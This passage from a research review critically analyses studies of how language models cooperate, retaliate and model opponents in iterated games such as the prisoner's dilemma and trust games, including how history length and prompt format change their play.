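One game was the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gets 200 points if both cooperate and 100 if both defect. In the Public Goods Game, three players each keep a point or put it into a pool, which grows by half before all three share it equally. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two players each claim 2, 3, 4 or 5 points. Both receive the lower claim, and if the claims differ, the player who claimed less gains 2 more points and the other loses 2. The Trust Game resembles the prisoner's dilemma, but its payoffs depend on the player's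 role.

| Game | Cooperative choice | Models whose cooperation fell | Largest fall between windows of 2 and 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Cooperate | 2 of 7 | GPT-OSS-20B, 92.1% to 20.6% |
| Public Goods Game | Contribute the point | 5 of 7 | GPT-OSS-120B, 75.4% to 4.0% |
| Traveler's Dilemma | Claim 5 | 5 of 7 | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, 88.9% to 8.0% |
| Trust Game | Cooperate | 6 of 7 | GPT-OSS-120B, 92.7% to 7.3% |

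Cooperation fell in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, a pattern Liu and colleagues call the memory curse. The drop exceeded 20 percentage points in 15 of them. The other three all involved Mistral-7B, whose cooperation in the Trust Game fell only from 37.8% to 34.8%.

The prisoner's dilemma was the least affected game. The table gives the percentage of cooperative moves.

| Visible rounds | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
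|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.4 | 99.1 | 92.1 | 36.2 | 23.4 | 16.7 | 12.3 | 20.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 81.7 | 100 | 96.9 | 93.6 | 95.5 | 94.3 | 91.3 | 85.3 |
| Each of the other five | 3–54 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The five models in the last row were Gemma-3-12B, GPT-OSS-120B, Llama-3.3-70B, Llama-4-Scout-17B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Once they could see at least one past round, they cooperated in practically every round. Liu and colleagues class them as immune to the curse in this game, but the models had almost no defections to respond to. It is unknown how they would treat a defector with 80 rounds visible.

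GPT-OSS-20B did defect, but its play doesn't look like tit-for-tat with either a short or a long visible history. Two tit-for-tat players who occasionally defect by mistake cooperate only half the time in the long run. With one round visible, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 99.1% of moves, so unless its few defections came right at the end, it must have returned to cooperation quickly. With 20 or more rounds visible and nothing else changed, it cooperated far less than half the time.

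### Whether a longer record makes models retaliate more

Liu and colleagues call the players with long windows "grudge-holders", but overall cooperation rates don't establish that a longer memory means more retaliation. Cooperation also falls if a model retaliates exactly as before but stops trying to get out of mutual defection.

Some of the published reasoning fits this second explanation better. With two rounds visible in the Trust Game, Gemma-3-12B chose to cooperate after its partner had defected, giving as its reason that this might break the pattern. With 80 rounds visible, in round 256, it chose to keep "mirroring" a partner that kept defecting. A tit-for-tat player would also keep defecting against such a partner. In these two examples, the longer record made Gemma less forgiving, but neither indicates that it would punish a first betrayal more severely. They are only illustrations,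 though, chosen from about 378,000 pieces of reasoning.

Liu and colleagues also counted how often the models' reasoning used defensive words, such as "betray", "risk" and "punish", and cooperative words, such as "trust", "mutual" and "sustain". As the window grew from 2 to 80, the frequency of defensive words changed little in the five models they report, with changes ranging from an 11% fall to a 7% rise. The frequency of cooperative words fell in all five, by 7% in Llama-4-Scout and by 57% in GPT-OSS-20B.

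The counts suggest that the models wrote less about cooperating when they saw longer records. They don't show the increase in defensive language one would expect if longer records had made the models more vengeful. But the drop in cooperative language could be either a cause or a result of the breakdown, since players stuck in mutual defection have little cooperation to discuss. The word lists are also crude. "Mutual defection" adds one word to each count, and "tit-for-tat" counts as cooperative even when a model is explaining why it will retaliate.

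Better evidence comes from Liu and colleagues, who matched players that saw 2 rounds of history with players that saw 80. The Trust Game had one player of each kind, and the Public Goods Game had one who saw 2 rounds and two who saw 80. The table gives each player's cooperation rate in per cent.

| Model | Trust Game, 2 rounds visible | Trust Game, 80 visible | Public Goods, 2 visible | Public Goods, 80 visible |
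|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 38.0 | 17.7 | 63.9 | 58.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 22.3 | 5.3 | 37.7 | 5.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 32.2 | 12.9 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 32.3 | 4.2 | 90.7 | 89.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 40.7 | 30.5 | 70.6 | 48.8 |

In the Trust Game, the player with the short window always cooperated more often than its partner with the long window, as a generous player would. The gap ranged from 10 to 28 percentage points. If either player had used tit-for-tat, the two rates would have been almost equal, so neither player was using it.

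The player with the short window was always Player 1, and the payoffs in this game differ by role, so part of the gap could come from the role. Swapping the windows would show how much. But GPT-OSS-20B and Mistral also showed large gaps in the Public Goods Game, where all players have the same payoffs.

Liu and colleagues also argue that distrust spreads from players with long windows to the rest of the group. This fits the results for GPT-OSS-20B, whose group cooperation rate fell from 47% to 28% when one of three players had a long window, and to 16% when two did. But Llama-4-Scout's group cooperation rate rose from 83% when all three players had short windows to about 90% when one or two had long ones. Liu and colleagues did not test mixed windows in the prisoner's dilemma.

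### Replacing the record with cooperation

A longer window makes the prompt longer and also changes what it contains. To separate these effects, Liu and colleagues kept 80 rounds visible in the Trust Game but replaced the older ones with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. The most recent rounds stayed real. These are the cooperation rates, in per cent:

| Model | 2 real rounds, nothing else | 80 real rounds | 40 invented, 40 real | 78 invented, 2 real |
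|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 51.2 | 9.5 | 10.6 | 84.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.7 | 3.4 | 13.5 | 36.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50.8 | 6.9 | 31.6 | 97.4 |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 45.0 | 2.2 | 11.6 | 87.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 37.8 | 34.8 | 28.5 | 45.4 |

All five models cooperated more when shown 78 invented rounds of cooperation and 2 real rounds than when shown 80 real rounds, although the prompts were equally long. They also cooperated more than when shown only the 2 real rounds, so a long history can make a model more cooperative if it is a history of cooperation.

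The invented rounds changed the model's own past moves as well as its partner's. The models may have cooperated because their partner looked trustworthy or because they appeared to have been cooperating all along. The experiment doesn't separate these possibilities.

In the Traveler's Dilemma, Liu and colleagues compared invented histories in which both players always claimed 5 with invented histories that mixed claims of 5 and 2 in roughly the proportions of the real games. The effect of the defections varied widely by model. With 78 invented rounds, the mixed history reduced GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation from 41.8% to 3.1% and Mistral's from 52.4% to 28.8%. Gemma's fell only from 99.0% to 94.5%, and the two Llama models stayed at 100%.

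### Why the two studies point in opposite directions

A longer record made Llama 2 more cooperative in *Nicer Than Humans* and GPT-OSS-20B less cooperative in *The Memory Curse*. One likely reason is that the models faced different opponents. Llama 2 played a program that defected whatever Llama 2 did, while GPT-OSS-20B played a copy of itself that read the same record. A few defections made both copies less likely to cooperate, which led to more defections, and a longer record kept the earlier ones visible.

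The models also differ in how they use a long prompt. If Fontana and colleagues are right, Llama 2 failed to act on the record as it grew and defaulted to cooperating. GPT-OSS-20B did act on its record, which led it to defect persistently. This would explain why the opponent's defections had less effect on Llama 2 as the history grew, but more effect on GPT-OSS-20B.

The studies can't settle the matter because they differ in too many other ways, including the payoffs, the labels and whether the model reasoned before choosing. Testing GPT-OSS-20B against a constant defector, and Llama 2 against itself, would show how much the effect of history length depends on the opponent and how much on the model.

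### The role of written reasoning

Liu and colleagues reran their games with a prompt that asked only for the action. They conclude that written reasoning generally makes the curse worse. In the Trust Game with 80 rounds visible, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 6.9% of the time with reasoning and 100% without it.

That comparison overstates the general effect, because it uses the game with the largest gap for each model. Some results go the other way. With 80 rounds visible in the Public Goods Game, Gemma contributed 53% of the time with reasoning and never without it. In the prisoner's dilemma, Mistral's cooperation no longer fell when it didn't reason, but GPT-OSS-20B's still fell from 96.8% with two rounds visible to 25.3% with 80. GPT-OSS-20B is a reasoning model, so it may have worked through its choice even when told not to explain it.

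Without reasoning, Gemma contributed 79% of the time in the Public Goods Game with three rounds visible and 0% with every other window. Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 61% of the time in the Trust Game with three rounds visible and 100% with every other window above zero. The two three-round values are close to those with reasoning, 71% and 51%, so some of the three-round runs may have used the wrong prompt. This wouldn't affect the comparison between windows of 2 and 80.

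Liu and colleagues also tried to change how a model reasons. In combinations where cooperation survived a long window, the reasoning contained more forward-looking phrases, such as "long-term" and "reputation", relative to phrases about risk and past patterns. To test whether this kind of reasoning protects cooperation, they collected 1,843 examples of it from the Public Goods Game and used most of them to train Mistral-7B further. With 80 rounds visible, Mistral's cooperation rose in all four games:

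| Game | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 85.3% | 100.0% |
| Public Goods Game | 50.3% | 99.9% |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 16.6% | 95.9% |
| Trust Game | 34.8% | 100.0% |

But 98% of the forward-looking training examples ended in a decision to cooperate, so Mistral could have learned to cooperate regardless of the reasoning. The training also did more than counter the effect of long records, because Mistral became much more cooperative with short windows too. In the Trust Game with two rounds visible, its cooperation rate rose from 37.8% to 92.1%.

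Liu and colleagues reply that the model can't simply have memorised an action label, because the other games used different labels. But in the prompts they print, A0 is the cooperative choice in the prisoner's dilemma and the Trust Game, as it was in training. The Traveler's Dilemma is a better test, because A0 is the lowest claim in that game and A3 is the cooperative one. The trained model did well there, although between 12% and 25% of its runs collapsed into low claims at windows of 5, 20 and 40 rounds.

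A model that always cooperates would pass all four tests. To show that the trained Mistral had learned to weigh the future, researchers would have to test whether it still retaliates against an opponent that keeps defecting.

### Agents that can walk away

Another study did find more negative language as the record grew. In *How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors*, Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki (2026) placed 100 agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash in a two-dimensional space. At each of 500 steps, an agent could move, and it played the prisoner's dilemma with every agent near it. Each agent had random scores for personality traits such as agreeableness and neuroticism, and saw up to three past encounters with each neighbour.

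| Past encounters visible | Cooperation | Average number of neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 17.6 |
| 1 | 26% | 3.8 |
| 2 | 14% | 2.7 |
| 3 | 8% | 2.5 |

Agents with no memory still saw whether each neighbour was currently cooperating or defecting, which is all the information tit-for-tat uses. They cooperated 90% of the time. Adding a single past encounter to the prompt ended most of that cooperation.

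An automated analysis of the agents' written reasons found that the agents interpreted their memories more negatively as the record grew, even early in the simulation. In *The Memory Curse*, the count of defensive words stayed flat, but that study counted words from a list rather than rating the tone of the text.

The assigned personalities probably contributed. The prompt asked each agent to explain its choice in terms of its personality and past interactions, and in one printed example an agent that defected gave as its reason that its high neuroticism made it anxious about being exploited. Hishiki and colleagues report that when agents had no assigned personalities, memory still had an effect but the agents broadly kept cooperating.

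The results also don't transfer directly to a two-player game. An agent had to make the same move towards all its neighbours, so it couldn't punish one defector without defecting against everyone else nearby. It could leave instead, and being alone was better than staying near a defector because each player lost a point when both defected, before an adjustment for distance.

### Limited memory in people

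Liu and colleagues compare their results with an experiment on people. In *Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), 368 students played 150 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma in groups of eight. Each student played a random member of the group in every round. The screen showed what the two had done in their last 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 encounters. Because partners were anonymous, students couldn't fill in the rest from memory.

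Cooperation fell to about 10% when no history was visible, but eventually rose above 50% with any visible history. It was highest with two visible encounters, at about 60% over the second half of the game, significantly higher than with none or with four.

Between 70% and 80% of the students mostly followed the majority rule in the first table, cooperating with partners who had cooperated in more than half of the visible encounters. This rule is the same as tit-for-tat when only one encounter is visible, and it helps explain two of the effects that Ma and colleagues found with longer records. Students who saw more encounters were less likely to break off a run of mutual cooperation, but those who had been defecting against each other found it harder to start cooperating again. Under the majority rule, one cooperative move wins back a partner who sees only the last encounter, while a partner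 who sees the last four has to see three cooperative moves.

Ma and colleagues combined the two effects in a formula for the probability of cooperating. If a partner cooperated in n of the L visible encounters, it is

(n/L)^(0.097L) × (1 − 0.30^L).

The second factor allows for unprovoked defection. If the partner cooperated in every visible encounter (n = L), the formula gives a 70% chance of cooperation with one encounter visible, 91% with two and 99% with four. The first factor lowers the chance when the record contains defections, and lowers it more when a longer record has the same share of defections. If the partner cooperated half the time, the chance is 80% with two encounters visible and 76% with four. The two constants were chosen to fit the average cooperation rates for the four window lengths, so the good match with those averages is weak evidence for the formula.

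In this experiment, longer records made it harder to recover from mutual defection but also made mutual cooperation more stable, and students who saw four encounters still ended up cooperating more than half the time. Liu and colleagues overstate these results when they cite the experiment as showing that people with long memories become overwhelmed by "historical noise" and hold grudges. Four encounters is also far fewer than 80, so the experiment can't show whether cooperation among people would collapse as it did with GPT-OSS-20B.

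## What happens when the record is erased, edited or reworded

A tit-for-tat player that lost its record of the game would have no last move to copy, so it would start again by cooperating. Liu and colleagues raised cooperation by replacing old rounds in the record with invented friendly ones. Monoli, Sciangula and colleagues deleted parts of the record in the middle of a game in *Strategic Amnesia in LLM Agents playing the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026).

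The researchers tested GPT-4o mini and o4-mini from OpenAI, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and a preview of Gemini 3 Flash from Google. Each game lasted 20 rounds with Axelrod's payoffs, against an opponent that always defected. After 14 rounds, the researchers left the record unchanged, removed the opponent's defections from it, or cut it to the last three or seven rounds. Half of the agents never saw any history. Half of the agents with history, and half of those without, wrote reflections on the game, which the software added to their later prompts. The researchers ran three games for each combination of model and conditions, 192 in all.

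Every agent that could see the history cooperated in the first round. In the second round, cooperation in the control group fell to 4% (one game in 24), and it stayed low after that. This pattern fits both tit-for-tat and grim trigger. Few of the agents can have been playing forgiver or win-stay, lose-shift, because both strategies would have cooperated every other round against this opponent.

### Cooperation after the edit

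A tit-for-tat player has no reason to change its play when the record is shortened, because the opponent defected in every round still in the record. Only removing the defections tests whether cooperation returns. The table shows the change in the cooperation rate from the first 14 rounds to the last six, in percentage points.

| Change to the record after 14 rounds | Agents that saw the history | Agents that saw no history |
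|---|---|---|
| None | −10.0 | −0.7 |
| Opponent's defections removed | −4.2 | −6.0 |
| Only the last three rounds kept | −7.0 | −1.7 |
| Only the last seven rounds kept | −9.2 | −4.9 |

In the left column, cooperation fell most where the record was unaltered, which doesn't support Monoli and colleagues' conclusion that erasing the evidence of defection made cooperation collapse further. They also call the seven-round cut the most aggressive, although it leaves more of the record than the three-round cut.

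Most of the fall in cooperation comes from the first round. Against this opponent, a tit-for-tat player cooperates once in the first 14 rounds and never in the last six, so its cooperation rate falls by 7.1 points even without an edit. The rate for agents that saw the history fell from 16.8% to 9.2%. Excluding the first round, when they all cooperated, lowers the earlier figure to 10.4% and reduces the fall from 7.6 points to about 1. For the agents whose record no longer showed defections, the same correction turns a fall of 4.2 points into a rise of about 2. The paper's methods section defines a measure that avoids this problem by comparing the round just before the edit with one just after it, but the tables compare averages over the two phases.

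I would not read much into the rise either. The right column shows differences of about 5 points between agents whose prompts contained no history to edit. The gap between the control and removal groups in the left column is only slightly larger, at about eight moves out of 144.

The main negative result still holds after the correction. Removing the defections from the history did not bring cooperation anywhere near its first-round level of 100%. But the opponent kept defecting, and the paper describes the history as only "briefly cleared". If each new defection then appeared in the prompt as usual, a tit-for-tat player would have cooperated for one round and then gone back to defecting, and an average over six rounds would mostly hide that one round of cooperation.

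### The 91.7% retaliation rate

The retaliation rate of 91.7% and forgiveness rate of 8.3% that Monoli and colleagues report are based on the agent's own last move, although they describe them as responses to the opponent's defections. They list 650 cases that follow cooperation and 1,846 that follow defection, but the opponent never cooperated, so the 650 can't refer to its moves. The two counts add up to 2,496, which is exactly the number of pairs of consecutive rounds in the first 14 rounds of 192 games (13 pairs per game).

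With the opponent always defecting, an agent that had just cooperated was in CD and one that had just defected was in DD. The paper's figures translate as follows:

| | First 14 rounds | Last six rounds |
|---|---|---|
| P(C after CD) | 0.599 | 0.714 |
| P(C after DD) | 0.083 | 0.071 |

The 91.7% figure is the probability that an agent defected again after mutual defection, so it measures persistence in defecting. A tit-for-tat player would score 100%, but so would a player who always defects and never retaliates.

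The first row looks more like a measure of retaliation, because it covers agents that had just been betrayed. They defected next only 40% of the time. This figure is also hard to interpret, because half of the agents couldn't see that the opponent had defected, and a model that cooperates in every round when it has no history raises the average cooperation rate. Measuring retaliation would also require the cooperation rates after CC and DC, which never occur against an opponent that always defects.

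The first round again explains most of the rise from 0.599 to 0.714. In all 96 games with visible history, the agent cooperated in the first round and nearly always defected in the second. Leaving out those 96 cases raises the 0.599 to about 0.70. The paper instead takes the rise as a sign that the edit polarised the agents, making the few remaining cooperators more committed.

### Written reflections

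Cooperation fell by 8.3 points among agents that wrote reflections and by 2.7 points among those that didn't. Monoli and colleagues argue that the reflections anchored the agents to their earlier judgement. If an agent had written that its opponent always defects, it would reread this after the researchers had removed the defections from the record, and it would keep defecting.

This is plausible, and the removal group is where the gap between agents with and without reflections was widest:

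| Change to the record | With reflections | Without reflections | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −7.8 | −2.9 | 5.0 |
| Opponent's defections removed | −9.3 | −0.8 | 8.5 |
| Only the last three rounds kept | −5.6 | −3.2 | 2.4 |
| Only the last seven rounds kept | −10.3 | −3.8 | 6.6 |

(The paper's text attributes the fall of 10.3 points to the three-round cut, but the overall averages fit only the seven-round cut.)

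The gap was already 5 points where the researchers changed nothing, so reflections that outlasted the edit can explain at most 3.6 points of the gap in the removal group, or about five moves.

Reflections had a much larger effect before the edit. Among agents that saw no history, those that didn't write reflections cooperated in exactly 50% of moves throughout. The average for all agents without history was 34.4% in the first 14 rounds, so those that wrote reflections must have cooperated only about 19% of the time. Either the reflections passed information about defections from one round to the next, or having to write them made the models defect more. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. If the first is right, these agents had a memory of the game even though they weren't shown its history.

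### Whether retaliation is "stateless"

The paper's central claim is that retaliation by language models is stateless, meaning that it depends only on the text in the prompt. This must be true of models that keep nothing between calls, so no result of the experiment could have contradicted it.

Monoli and colleagues also make the stronger claim that a model cooperates at its base rate once the prompt no longer shows a hostile opponent. Their data don't fit this well, because removing the defections left cooperation far below its first-round level. They attribute this to the agents' own reflections and stated strategies, which were still in the prompt. If so, the edit removed only part of the cause, and the claim remains untested. Elsewhere they describe a "consolidated behavioral state that persists beyond the availability of its basis", which is close to the opposite of stateless.

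I think the word "grudge" causes some of the confusion here. If a note in the prompt calls the opponent untrustworthy and leads the model to defect after the evidence is gone, it has the same effect on play as a grudge. The note is easier to delete because it is text, but the model is no more forgiving while the note is there.

The base rate of cooperation is also doubtful. Monoli and colleagues estimate it at roughly 34% to 50%, from agents that saw no history. No agent has any history in the first round, so the groups with and without memory should have played alike then. But every agent with memory cooperated in that round, while the reported cooperation rate for the group without memory was between 25% and 42% in all 20 rounds.

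Gemini 3 Flash is the clearest case. Without reflections, it cooperated in 12 of its 336 moves (3.57%) over the first 14 rounds. Those 12 moves were the opening moves of the 12 games with visible history. It then defected to the end of each game, as tit-for-tat and grim trigger would. In the games without history it never cooperated, even in the first round, when there were no past rounds to show. The two prompts must therefore differ in something besides the record of past rounds, and that difference alone was enough to reverse its opening move.

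If everything were deleted, including the reflections, the agents would very likely cooperate again because the prompt would be the same as in the first round, except perhaps for the round number. This test would therefore show less about their strategy than it seems to. A more useful test would delete the reflections and the record separately, and have the opponent start cooperating at the same moment. An agent playing tit-for-tat would return to cooperation even with the record intact, while one playing grim trigger would do so only if the old defections were deleted.

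### The same record as a table or in sentences

A tit-for-tat player should make the same moves when past rounds are rewritten in another format, because rewriting, unlike deleting rounds, doesn't change the information in the prompt. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this with GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, which extends their earlier paper, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*. The figures below come from the later paper unless otherwise noted.

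The games lasted ten rounds and used Axelrod's payoffs, with 30 runs per condition. The record was either a table listing the moves and points for each round, or a series of sentences such as "In round 1, you chose Cooperate and the opponent chose Defect." Each version came with or without summary statistics, which gave both players' cooperation rates, their points and counts of the joint outcomes. The printed template counts CC, CD and DD but has no separate entry for DC, so a model would have to work out from the other numbers which player had defected while the other cooperated.

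Each model played a copy of itself and four scripted opponents: tit-for-tat, always cooperate, always defect, and one that moved at random. The table shows the largest difference in cooperation between any two of the four formats, in percentage points.

| Model | Self-play | Scripted opponents (average of four) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 6.2 | 5.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.7 | 11.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.8 | 2.7 |
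| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.0 | 1.9 |

In self-play, only GPT-5.2's difference was statistically significant. It cooperated 6.2 points less often when the record was written in sentences than when it was in a table, with no statistics in either. Gemini's difference was more than twice as large, but its games varied too much for 30 runs to establish it, so Gemini may still be sensitive to the format.

Adding summary statistics had no consistent effect in self-play. It raised GPT-5.2's cooperation by 1.8 points when the record was in sentences and lowered it by 1.3 when the record was a table. This is mild evidence against a model relying on its opponent's overall cooperation rate, which the statistics include. But self-play is a poor test of this when both copies cooperate nearly all the time.

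Adding statistics to a record written in sentences changed Claude's cooperation by an average of 11.4 points against scripted opponents, compared with 2.3 points in self-play. Ye and colleagues calculate a 95% confidence interval of 6.8 to 11.3 points for the difference, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

Ye and colleagues average the size of the shift against each of the four opponents, ignoring its direction. An average of 11.4 could come from similar shifts against all four or from a shift of about 46 points against one and none against the others. The average also doesn't show whether the statistics made Claude more cooperative. Because sizes can't be negative, random shifts don't cancel out, and even a model that ignored the format completely would score somewhat above zero, so the smallest values in the right column may reflect only random variation.

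### A larger effect from the description of the player

All of these agents had a persona, a short description telling them to maximise their long-term payoff and study the opponent for exploitable patterns, so the format results describe players instructed to be competitive. Ye and colleagues also varied the layout of the persona, which had a much larger effect than the layout of the record. Turning the persona's two sentences into bullet points, with almost the same wording, reduced GPT-5.2's cooperation in self-play from 98.2% to 23.0%. The largest differences between persona layouts were 77.7 points for Claude, 36.0 for Gemini and 7.7 for DeepSeek.

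Putting the persona in a table lowered GPT-5.2's cooperation in self-play by only 1.2 percentage points, but changed it by an average of 58.9 percentage points against the scripted opponents. The earlier paper gives an example of a similar shift. Against the opponent that always cooperated, GPT-5.2 earned 2.00 points more per round with the table than with the plain sentences. Cooperating with that opponent earns 3 points and defecting earns 5, so GPT-5.2 must have defected in essentially every round with the table and cooperated in essentially every round with the plain sentences.

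A player that defects from the first round isn't retaliating for anything. With the same persona table, GPT-5.2 cooperated in about 97% of its moves against a copy of itself. The prompts also differed: the self-play prompt described the opponent as another model with the same prompt framing, while the other described it as following a fixed policy but did not specify the policy. Akata and colleagues similarly found that GPT-4 defected from the start against an opponent whose plan it had been told. A researcher who ran only the self-play games could have concluded that GPT-5.2 was nice in Axelrod's sense, meaning never the first to defect, under both layouts.

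### What the shifts mean for the tit-for-tat label

If a model's response to a given last round changes with the format, the model isn't following tit-for-tat exactly. A change in its overall cooperation rate is weaker evidence, because a few slips can change that rate a lot once the other player responds to them.

If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake in round 2 of a ten-round game, the two then take turns retaliating, and their joint cooperation rate falls from 100% to 55%. A format that caused one such mistake in every seven games would lower the average rate by about 6 percentage points, as much as the shift for GPT-5.2. For the same fall, grim trigger players would have to make one mistake in about 13 games, and win-stay, lose-shift players two in every five. The fall for GPT-5.2 could also come from more frequent defection in round 10, which the prompt identified as the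 last, and would then not involve retaliation.

The software could also have caused slips. If it couldn't read a model's answer after one retry, it recorded a defection, which then appeared in the other copy's next prompt.

A model's cooperation rate can stay stable even when its strategy changes, because tit-for-tat and grim trigger both cooperate until the other player defects. The small shifts in DeepSeek's cooperation rate in self-play therefore don't show that it uses the same strategy in all four formats.

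The probabilities of cooperating after CC, CD, DC and DD in each format are missing. According to the earlier paper, the researchers logged both players' actions in every round, so they could calculate these probabilities from the existing games. Where a game never reached DC or DD, they could show the model a made-up record, as Pal and colleagues did, and write it in all four formats. The model's choices might well differ between formats, since a small change of wording altered Llama's choices in Pal and colleagues' study.

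Ye and colleagues recommend that researchers decide before an experiment how much the results can vary before a claim no longer holds. For tit-for-tat, a reasonable standard would be that both differences that define retaliation stay close to 1 in every format. No model has yet passed such a test. Anwar and Georgalos's finding that GPT-5.2 mostly played tit-for-tat comes from one way of presenting the game, and the persona experiments are a good reason to apply the label to the model and its prompt together.

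## Whether models copy the last move, continue a pattern or form a view of the opponent

If a change of layout can switch a model from cooperating to defecting, calling its play tit-for-tat describes some of its moves but doesn't explain them. At least four things could explain why a model defects after a betrayal.

The simplest explanation is a copying rule, in which only the opponent's last move matters. Another is that the model continues a pattern. A language model learns to predict how a text goes on, and a record with nine lines of "you chose F" makes a tenth F likely, so the model's own past moves would matter a great deal. This explains why a model continues to defect better than it explains why the model starts. If the opponent defects after nine rounds of cooperation, the pattern in the model's own moves is still to cooperate.

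A third possibility is opponent modelling, where the model infers what kind of player it faces and chooses its moves accordingly. The last is recall, where the model recognises the game and follows published advice without working out a strategy. Textbooks and articles describe tit-for-tat so often that it is almost certainly in the model's training data.

| Explanation | Against an opponent that always cooperates | What should change the model's choice |
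|---|---|---|
| Copying rule | Cooperates throughout | Only the opponent's last move |
| Pattern continuation | Repeats whatever it has mostly done | Its own past moves |
| Opponent modelling | Defects once it is sure, if it wants points | Any evidence about the opponent |
| Recall of tit-for-tat | Cooperates throughout | Words or payoffs that identify the game |

### Reading a model's view of its opponent

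The closest look at opponent modelling is *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Das and Dube, 2026), a project led by Chaipat Tirapongprasert. Das and Dube used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, an open 14-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The model played 50 games of 30 rounds against each of five scripted opponents: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat, grim trigger and one that moved at random. The prompt gave Axelrod's payoffs, the last ten rounds and the 70% chance of another round, but didn't name the game or the opponent's strategy.

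The researchers cut off the model's reasoning after each sentence and asked it a multiple-choice question, either which of five types the opponent was or whether to cooperate or defect. They recorded the probability the model gave to each answer letter. The probabilities after sentence 20, for example, show which answer the model would lean towards if it had to stop reasoning there. Because the opponent question lists the five types, the model may be choosing among categories it wouldn't have used on its own.

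In round 14 of one game against the unconditional cooperator, the model repeated the prompt for ten sentences. It then wrote that the opponent nearly always cooperated, reviewed the record several times, and concluded around sentence 34 that the opponent had cooperated whatever the model did. Within about five more sentences, the model's probability of defecting jumped and stayed high.

Across games, the model's final probability for the correct type averaged 0.65 in the first ten rounds against this opponent, and its probability of defecting averaged 0.60. In the last ten rounds, the averages were 1.0 and 0.98. In one printed game, the model cooperated for seven rounds and defected for the remaining 23, which earned it 136 points. Tit-for-tat would have cooperated in all 30 rounds and earned 90. Continuing a pattern doesn't explain the switch either, since the model had cooperated in every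 round before it.

Opponent modelling fits best, but it can't fully explain the first defection. After seven rounds of mutual cooperation, the model had to defect to find out whether the opponent would retaliate, so it took a risk the first time. Only its later defections could be based on how the opponent had responded.

The readings taken before and after the model's reasoning show how much the opponent's type mattered. The defection probabilities below are calculated from the paper's figures for how often the model leaned towards the best move.

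| Opponent | Type identified, before reasoning | After | Probability of defecting, before reasoning | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 2% | 88% | 0.27 | 0.83 |
| Always defects | 91% | 96% | 0.34 | 0.94 |
| Random | 0% | 26% | 0.32 | 0.87 |
| Tit-for-tat | 49% | 51% | 0.29 | 0.65 |

Before any reasoning, the model was about as likely to defect against a constant cooperator as against a constant defector. If it had been copying the opponent's last move, it would almost never have defected against the cooperator and almost always have defected against the defector. When asked about the opponent at this stage, the model identified the constant defector 91% of the time but still leaned towards cooperating with it, so it could identify the opponent without using that information to choose its move.

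Reasoning then raised the probability of defecting against every opponent in the table. The increase was smallest against tit-for-tat, as opponent modelling predicts, but the general shift towards defection was larger than the differences between opponents. Good play against the random opponent is therefore weak evidence of opponent modelling, because the model seldom identified that opponent and defecting is the best reply to it.

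Against tit-for-tat, the model did worse after reasoning than before. In 94.6% of the rounds where it ended with the wrong opponent type, it had held the right one earlier in the same reasoning. Das and Dube describe this as premature commitment to a wrong belief. However, tit-for-tat, grim trigger and always defect look identical once all ten visible rounds are mutual defection. Das and Dube acknowledge that, in general, different strategies can look identical in truncated records.

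The model could still have tested the opponent by cooperating once. With a 70% chance of another round, staying in mutual defection is worth about 3.3 points. A test is worth 7 points if the opponent plays tit-for-tat and 2.3 if it never cooperates again, so testing is better if the chance of tit-for-tat is above roughly 21%. In the last ten rounds, the model's average probability for tit-for-tat was 0.43, though the probability was high in some games and low in others.

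### Whether the belief causes the choice

In these games, the measured belief about the opponent tended to change before the measured action did. The belief settled after a median of 40% of the reasoning against the unconditional cooperator and 88% against tit-for-tat, while the action settled only at about 98%. This order would be expected if the belief drove the choice, but it doesn't prove that it did, because the model may simply write about the opponent first and the decision last.

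In the study's only causal test, Das and Dube removed one sentence at a time and measured how much the model's word-by-word predictions changed in the later sentences. Removing the sentence about the opponent's steady cooperation changed the predictions for sentences in which the belief later settled. This shows that the written reasoning affects what follows. But they kept the later sentences fixed, so the model could not reason its way to a different decision. They also did not change the belief itself, and leave that kind of intervention to future work.

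They also decoded words from the model's intermediate layers. Words about punishment appeared in about 70% of the reasoning segments when the opponent played tit-for-tat and 59% when it always cooperated, often in rounds where the written text did not contain them. This is again a correlation, but it suggests the written text leaves some things out.

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, trained simple classifiers to read an opponent's strategy from the internal states of Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. The classifiers were more accurate than the models' own answers when asked. But pushing the internal states towards a particular belief changed the models' actions only weakly. The models would have earned more in about 95% of games if they had acted optimally on the decoded beliefs.

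Their prompt for repeated games allowed only a one-letter answer, while the DeepSeek model reasoned at length. The two results are compatible if a model needs written reasoning to use its view of its opponent to choose a move. The DeepSeek model's readings before reasoning also support this explanation. But Sobotka and colleagues used games with random payoffs and opponents that ignored the model's moves, so their result is not direct evidence about retaliation.

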